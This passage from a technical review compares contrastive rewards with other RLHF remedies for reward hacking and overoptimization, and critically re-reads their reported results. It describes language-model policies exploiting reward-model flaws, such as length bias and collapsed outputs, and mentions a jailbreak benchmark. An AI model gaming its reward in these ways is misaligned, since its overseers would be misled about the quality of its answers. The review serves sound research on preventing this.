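Shen and colleagues repeated the training with 1, 3 and 5 baseline answers (k) and concluded that more of them generally bring larger improvements. The results support using more than one, but don't clearly support using more than three.

| | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, margin over PPO | 15.7 | 11.7 | 17.7 |
| Helpfulness, margin over PPO | 2.9 | 14.7 | 18.5 |
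| Summarization, margin over PPO | 3.0 | 15.0 | 28.0 |
| HH-RLHF, mean UltraRM score | 7.973 | 8.282 | 8.248 |
| Summarization, mean UltraRM score | 6.788 | 6.867 | 6.824 |
| PKU safety, mean UltraRM score | 7.303 | 7.414 | 7.374 |

The mean UltraRM score peaks at k = 3 baseline answers on all three datasets. It drops by only about 0.04 points on each dataset between k = 3 and k = 5, which may not be meaningful. A plateau would be expected because the random error in the baseline mean falls by 42% between one answer and three, but only by a further 23% between three and five. With k = 1 on HH-RLHF, the contrastive policy scored below ordinary PPO's 8.204.

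The human-assisted margins rise more steeply, but two of the summarization figures depend on how the table is read. Its heading lists the results as win, lose, tie, but the printed margins don't fit that order in any of the nine rows. Seven rows fit win, tie, lose, while the summarization rows for k = 1 and k = 3 fit only lose, tie, win. If those two rows followed the same order as the other seven, the contrastive policy would have lost to PPO by 3 and 15 points. UltraRM gave it win rates of 74% and 81% in the same comparisons, so the positive margins are more plausible, but the table alone is not enough to confirm them.

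### Mistral-7B and the public benchmarks

For two public benchmarks, Shen and colleagues switched to another small 2023 model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, as the SFT model. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers to 80 two-part questions on a 10-point scale, the contrastive policy scored 6.90, PPO 6.88, the SFT model without further training 6.83, and DPO 6.68.

The lead over PPO is negligible, at fewer than four rating points in total across 160 answers. The contrastive policy was ahead on one of the two component scores (7.281 to 7.150) and behind on the other (6.525 to 6.612). MT-Bench is also poor at separating similar models. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) compared it with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers. The two rankings had a correlation of 89.9%, but agreement was only 22.6% on a measure that accounts for statistical uncertainty. Shen and colleagues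 nevertheless describe 6.90 as beating Llama-2-70b-chat's 6.86 by a "big margin".

The results on RED-EVAL are better. This benchmark uses three prompt templates to measure how often a model gives harmful answers to questions designed to get around its safety training, so lower scores are better.

| Policy | Chain of Utterances | Chain of Thoughts | Standard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.970 | 0.206 | 0.241 | 0.472 |
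| DPO | 0.462 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.161 |
| PPO | 0.239 | 0.105 | 0.005 | 0.116 |
| Contrastive rewards | 0.101 | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.043 |

Rates such as 0.005 and 0.025 suggest about 200 questions per template. If so, the difference from PPO has a sampling error of roughly 7 points on the first template and 5 on the second, compared with measured differences of 13.8 and 8.0 points. Shen and colleagues claim the lowest rate on every template, but DPO's was lower on the second and third, by about one question each. They don't report how often the policies refused harmless questions, so some of the improvement could come from refusing more questions of every kind.

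### Hard prompts

Shen and colleagues also divided the prompts into two groups by the average score of their baseline answers and measured how much each group's scores rose during training. Prompts with low baseline scores improved more on all three datasets. They concluded that the method helps most on challenging prompts.

The greater improvement on hard prompts contradicts the paper's interpretation of its theorem, that the method gives those prompts less weight. The paper presents both effects as benefits and doesn't discuss the conflict. The corrected formula predicts neither the lower weight nor the greater improvement.

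However, a low baseline score doesn't necessarily mean that a prompt is hard. It may reflect the reward model's arbitrary offset for that prompt. Some prompts will also be in the low group because their five baseline answers happened to be poor, and new answers would tend to score higher even without training. Prompts whose first answers were bad also have more room to improve.

Subtraction could still help these prompts by removing the disadvantage they have in PPO while the critic is inaccurate. Showing this would require comparing the low group's gains with PPO's gains on the same prompts, preferably with a different judge, because the gains here are measured with the same reward model used for training.

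### What the experiments left out

The most surprising omission is a test with a known amount of label noise. Shen and colleagues relied only on the noise already in the public datasets. They could have flipped 10%, 20% and 40% of the preference labels, trained a reward model on each set, and compared PPO with and without contrastive rewards. If the method counters noise, its advantage over plain PPO should grow as more labels are flipped.

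Shen and colleagues also didn't measure overoptimization, which would have meant plotting an independent measure of quality against the KL distance, as Gao and colleagues did in 2022. They kept the version of each policy with the highest reward on validation prompts. If a policy has started to exploit the reward model, that version may be much worse than an earlier one. Because the results compare only one version of each policy, they can't show whether contrastive rewards delay the decline in quality or prevent it.

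The experiments did not test the scaling factor λ separately. By weakening the KL penalty, λ may have let the contrastive policies move further from the SFT model than the PPO policies did. Running contrastive rewards without λ, and ordinary PPO with a lower β, would have helped check this. Reporting the final KL distances would also have helped, with almost no extra work.

Answer length is another possible explanation. The paper doesn't report lengths, and the human judges of HH-RLHF were told to count more comprehensive answers as better. But GPT-4 was told to ignore length, and the summarization judges were told to prefer concise summaries, so length is less likely to explain the summarization result.

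Shen and colleagues also compared their method with a narrow set of alternatives. They cite work on reward-model ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models to reduce the effect of their errors, but they didn't test against one. They didn't try other baselines for each prompt either, such as the average score of the current policy's answers. The experiments therefore don't show whether answers from the SFT model make a particularly good baseline or whether any reasonable average would do.

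Finally, the PPO comparison may not have been fair. Shen and colleagues don't make clear whether the PPO policies kept the division by a running standard deviation that had slowed learning. If they did, part of the contrastive method's lead comes from dropping that division, which doesn't require baseline answers.

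## How the method compares with other remedies for reward hacking

Contrastive reward methods, like several related methods, score an answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. Subtracting a per-prompt baseline cannot change the best policy on its own. Two of the related methods, AdvPO and Preference as Reward, add a step that lets the baseline change the best policy. Other remedies try to correct the reward model's errors or limit their effect during training.

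### Baselines from the current policy

ReMax, RLOO and GRPO have no critic and instead compute a baseline during training from the current policy's own answers. ReMax uses the score of the greedy answer, which the policy generates by choosing the most likely token at every step (*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, 2024). RLOO, from *Back to Basics* (2024), samples several answers and compares each one's score with the mean score of the others. GRPO subtracts the mean score of the whole group and usually divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

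These baselines rise as the policy improves, whereas the stored average in contrastive rewards stays fixed and becomes outdated. In the earlier example with two answers that score 6.5 and 5.5, a baseline of 6 removed all the variance from the gradient estimates. An outdated baseline of 5 would give estimates of 0.75 and −0.25, which still average to the correct 0.25 but are noisier. PPO's critic can learn to correct for the outdated baseline. But the stored average adds almost no computation during training, while the other methods need at least one more answer per prompt at every step.

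An up-to-date baseline doesn't prevent reward hacking either. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. The reward-model score kept rising while the policy's win rate against the SFT model fell from about 68% to 52%.

### AdvPO and the worst-case margin

AdvPO (Adversarial Policy Optimization) also subtracts the score of a reference answer, but it trains the policy against a range of plausible reward functions instead of one. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*. Three of them, Xiaoying Zhang, Wei Shen and Yang Liu, also co-authored the contrastive-reward paper.

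The last layer of a reward model multiplies a vector of features of the answer by a vector of weights, φ. AdvPO treats the features as reliable and the weights as uncertain, because the weights depend entirely on a limited set of human comparisons. It defines a region of plausible weights around the trained ones and maximises

min over φ of the average of [ r_φ(x, y) − r_φ(x, y_ref) ],

minus the usual KL penalty. Here y_ref is the reference answer. The policy therefore tries to beat the reference by as much as possible under the least favourable weights.

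Suppose there are only two candidate reward functions and two possible answers, A and B:

| | Function 1 | Function 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of A | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Score of B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Score of the reference | 4 | 0 | |
| A minus reference | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B minus reference | −1 | 3 | −1 |

B has the higher worst-case raw score, at 3 to A's 2. But A scores above the reference under both functions, while B scores below it under function 1, so A has the better worst-case margin over the reference. A's low score under function 2 is no reason to avoid A, since function 2 scores the reference even lower.

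With a single reward function, the reference would cancel out like any other per-prompt constant, as Zhang and colleagues note in a proof. It matters in AdvPO only because it changes which weights are worst.

The worst-case margin also has a simple formula. Let g be the average features of the policy's answers minus those of the references, φ̂ the trained weights, M a matrix summarising the features in the preference data and b the size of the uncertainty region. The margin is then

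g·φ̂ − b √(gᵀM⁻¹g).

The second term penalizes answers for differing from the references, most heavily when they differ in ways that the preference data rarely contained. AdvPO therefore addresses errors on unfamiliar answers. It offers less protection against a length bias that the human labels support, because with plenty of data behind that bias, the reward model's uncertainty about it would be low.

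Zhang and colleagues ran the kind of overoptimization test the contrastive-reward paper lacks. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a gold reward model. They also flipped 30% of the preference labels and removed the KL penalty. Under PPO, the gold score eventually fell while the trained reward model's score kept climbing. AdvPO stayed closer to the SFT model and kept a high gold score.

The AdvPO experiments also used real human labels for training, and GPT-4 and people judged the answers, as in the contrastive-reward paper. Of the methods compared with AdvPO, PPO with references is the closest to a contrastive reward with one baseline answer, because it subtracts the reference score without AdvPO's worst-case search. The table gives AdvPO's margins with 95% sampling error, calculated from the 200 HH-RLHF prompts and 100 prompts from TL;DR, OpenAI's Reddit summarization set.

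| AdvPO's margin over | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 11.0 ± 9.8 | 57.0 ± 15.2 |
| PPO with references | 10.5 ± 10.7 (printed as 10.0) | 16.0 ± 18.7 |
| AdvPO without references | 6.0 ± 11.3 | 57.0 ± 15.0 |

On TL;DR, the references seem to account for most of the improvement. AdvPO beat PPO by 57 points but beat PPO with references by only 16, and AdvPO without references lost to the full version as badly as PPO did. This fits the 28-point margin over PPO that Shen and colleagues reported for contrastive rewards on summarization. On HH-RLHF, though, adding references to PPO made almost no difference.

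This evidence for plain subtraction is indirect. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare PPO with references directly against PPO, and the two methods' margins against a common opponent may not predict the result of that comparison. The references may also have been human-approved answers. In the test with the gold reward model, they were the preferred answers from the dataset. Zhang and colleagues don't specify the references for the human-judged test, but they credit the large TL;DR gain to the references' quality.

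The scaling factor λ could again explain some of the gain, because AdvPO uses the same rescaling as contrastive rewards. A better reference leaves a smaller margin, which increases λ and weakens the KL penalty.

### Preference as Reward

Preference as Reward, which Fu and colleagues proposed in 2025 and have since revised, passes the centred score through the sigmoid function σ:

reward = average over the reference answers bᵢ of σ( r(x, y) − r(x, bᵢ) ).

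The references come from the SFT model, as in contrastive rewards. Each term is the Bradley–Terry probability that the new answer beats one reference, so the reward is always between 0 and 1.

In the earlier example, the answer to prompt A had a contrastive reward of 1.0. Its Preference as Reward score, which uses a sigmoid, is 0.73. Suppose the policy finds a flaw in the reward model that raises the raw score from 3.0 to 13.0. The contrastive reward rises to 11.0, but the Preference as Reward score rises only to about 1.00.

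A bound limits exploitation because it flattens the reward at high scores. Subtraction moves every score by the same amount and leaves the gain from each additional point unchanged. For example, the earlier length bonus of 0.1 points multiplied the odds of the longer answer by 7.4 under contrastive rewards without λ, however high the two answers scored. With the sigmoid and one reference, the factor is 1.65 if the shorter answer scores the same as the reference and 1.01 if it scores 5 points higher.

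The drawback is that real improvements at high scores also barely raise the reward. The sigmoid does little to reduce errors near the starting point, where it is steepest, so a misleading feature worth 2 points would still raise the reward from 0.50 to 0.88.

Centring matters here because the sigmoid flattens at high scores. If the SFT model's answers to a prompt score 6, an uncentred sigmoid starts at 0.998, and an extra point adds less than 0.002. After subtraction the reward starts at 0.5, and the same point adds 0.23. Without centring, a prompt's offset would determine how much the policy could learn from that prompt. Contrastive rewards do not have this problem, because an offset is harmless in a linear reward.

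In experiments, Fu and colleagues found that centred versions of the sigmoid and similar curves gave higher win rates than uncentred ones. They also found that one reference answer worked about as well as ten, whereas Shen and colleagues generally got weaker results with one baseline answer than with three.

The main comparison tested seven rival remedies by training Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, with PPO on UltraFeedback. A language model judged the trained models' answers against the SFT model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, with a correction for length.

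| Method | Win rate over SFT model | Mean length |
|---|---|---|
| Preference as Reward | 70.8% | 1,207 |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| WARM | 60.7% | 1,073 |
| Log-sigmoid transform | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Plain PPO | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Clipping | 0.0% | 3,096 |

The two methods missing from the table, which trained the reward model differently, also scored 0.0%.

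Plain PPO's win rate of 0.1% means that it had collapsed, and its answers included meaningless strings of technical words. The KL coefficient was 0.005, a tenth of the value Shen and colleagues used, and the scores come from the end of training instead of each method's best point. The test therefore mainly measures resistance to collapse. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does little to improve a policy at its best. It instead keeps the policy good for longer, so the exact stopping point matters less.

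Fu and colleagues did not include contrastive rewards among the seven rival methods they tested, though an appendix gives the formula. They also tested no other method that centres rewards per prompt without bounding them. The closest rival subtracts a running mean and divides by a running standard deviation. Its 0.03% result is weak evidence about contrastive rewards, because the method uses one mean for all prompts and so leaves the differences between prompts in place.

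The competing methods show that the form of the bound matters. Clipping kept each score within one standard deviation of the running mean, so its upper limit rose as the scores rose. The log-sigmoid transform subtracts a high reference score, the 85th percentile of a normal curve fitted to the reference scores, then takes the logarithm of the sigmoid of the result. It flattens high scores much as the sigmoid alone does but has no lower limit. Min-max scaling maps scores to a fixed range using the lowest and highest seen so far. It came within four points of the best method without a per-prompt baseline, although its win rate fell when training continued for a second epoch.

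Fu and colleagues think bounding the reward helps mainly by keeping the critic stable, but their theorem offers little support for this. It limits the variance of returns to 1/(1 − γ)², which is a million at their setting of γ = 0.999, while the variance of a single reward between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.25.

Better evidence comes from GRPO, which has no critic and gained less from the method. On Llama-3.1-8B, the final win rate was about 62% with the method and 52% with unshaped rewards. On Qwen3-4B, it was slightly lower with the method (81%) than without it (84%). But GRPO may also have gained less because it divides by the standard deviation. If two answers lead the reference by 5 and 6 points, the sigmoid shrinks the difference between them from 1 to 0.004, and the division then scales it back to full size.

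### Remedies that act on the errors

Contrastive rewards and Preference as Reward both leave the reward model unchanged and transform its scores. Other remedies change the reward model or the answers the policy learns from, and most could be combined with a baseline.

Ensembles were the standard proposal in 2023. They score each answer with several reward models and use, for example, the average score minus a penalty for disagreement. This addresses errors that differ between models, such as those from random mislabelling or unfamiliar answers. It can't detect a bias that all the models share, and every extra model takes memory and computation. In the AdvPO experiments on TL;DR, an ensemble of three models lost to AdvPO by 57 points, the same margin as plain PPO. However, the ensemble's models had 3 billion parameters each, while PPO's reward model had 7 billion. WARM averages the weights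 of several reward models into one, which takes less memory and computation to run. Its 60.7% result in the Gemma2-2B test used five models.

InfoRM is meant to stop the reward model from relying on misleading features such as length. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) train the reward model to keep information that predicts human preferences and discard the rest. Across 4 language models and 15 datasets, they found that reward-hacked answers were outliers in the reward model's internal representation, so they also penalise the policy for producing outliers. However, if the human labels favour longer answers, length predicts preference and the reward model will keep it.

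Policy filtration targets random errors that are worse at some score levels than at others. In *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) found that middling scores were the least reliable guide to whether code was correct. Their method samples several answers per prompt and trains on only some of them, such as the best- and worst-scoring. They report gains of 7.9% on the HumanEval coding test and 10.0% on a harder set of LeetCode contest problems.

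The filtration method chooses its selection rule by R², the share of variance in correctness that the reward scores explain. Keeping the highest- and lowest-scoring answers raised R² from 0.886 to 0.952 for the SFT model. Part of that rise is automatic, since R² tends to increase when a sample contains more extreme scores. The finding may also not carry over to chat. Filtration would keep the highest-scoring answers, but Fu and colleagues found that in chat the score was a poor guide to the judged win rate once the reward model gave an answer more than about an 80% chance of beating the reference.

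Off-policy correction addresses the policy's drift away from the answers the reward model was trained on. Ackermann and colleagues pause reinforcement learning, retrain the reward model with more weight on labelled pairs that the current policy is likely to generate, and then resume. On TL;DR, this raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, judged by a gold reward model.

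The reweighting may not account for most of the improvement. To keep it stable, Ackermann and colleagues raise the weights to the power 0.001, so a pair that has become a million times as likely counts less than 2% more. At each pause they also start measuring the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the SFT model. In a single-run comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Lowering β in ordinary PPO did not do as well.

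Pessimistic reward models target overestimated answers, which a policy is most likely to exploit. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly picks the highest-scoring of 64 sampled answers and trains the reward model to lower its score relative to a reference answer, while still fitting the human preferences. The reference is needed here too, because without it training could lower the score by subtracting a constant from every answer's score, which would not affect the fit to the preferences.

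Xu and colleagues ran PPO on TL;DR without a KL penalty. The policy trained with a pessimistic reward model won 40.8% of comparisons with human summaries, while the policy trained with an ordinary reward model won 7.2%. With the KL penalty, however, the ordinary reward model's policy won 40.2%. They therefore showed that pessimism can replace the KL penalty, but not that it produces much better summaries.

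*CleanRM* corrects random labelling errors before they reach the reward model. It needs a small set of trusted labels, which made up 5% of the data in the experiments. For each remaining label, a small network estimates two error rates, one for good answers marked bad and one for bad answers marked good. The network learns these rates by making the corrected labels resemble the trusted labels of similar answers. The reward model then trains on a loss corrected for those rates. This is much like the corrected rewards of Wang, Liu and Li, except that each answer has its own rates.

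Correcting for label errors with individual rates worked better than using one rate for all labels. On the PKU safety data, the reward model's R² on clean test labels was 0.652 without correction, 0.689 with a single rate and 0.803 with individual rates. The gain carried over to training with GRPO, where Qwen3-8B's score on the HarmBench safety test rose from 0.665 to 0.794, compared with 0.749 for the best competing method.

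These experiments used simulated errors and labels for single answers, so they don't show how well the method handles real mistakes in pairwise comparisons. The correction also depends on the trusted labels. If the experts who supply them prefer longer answers too, the reward model will learn that preference as if it were correct.
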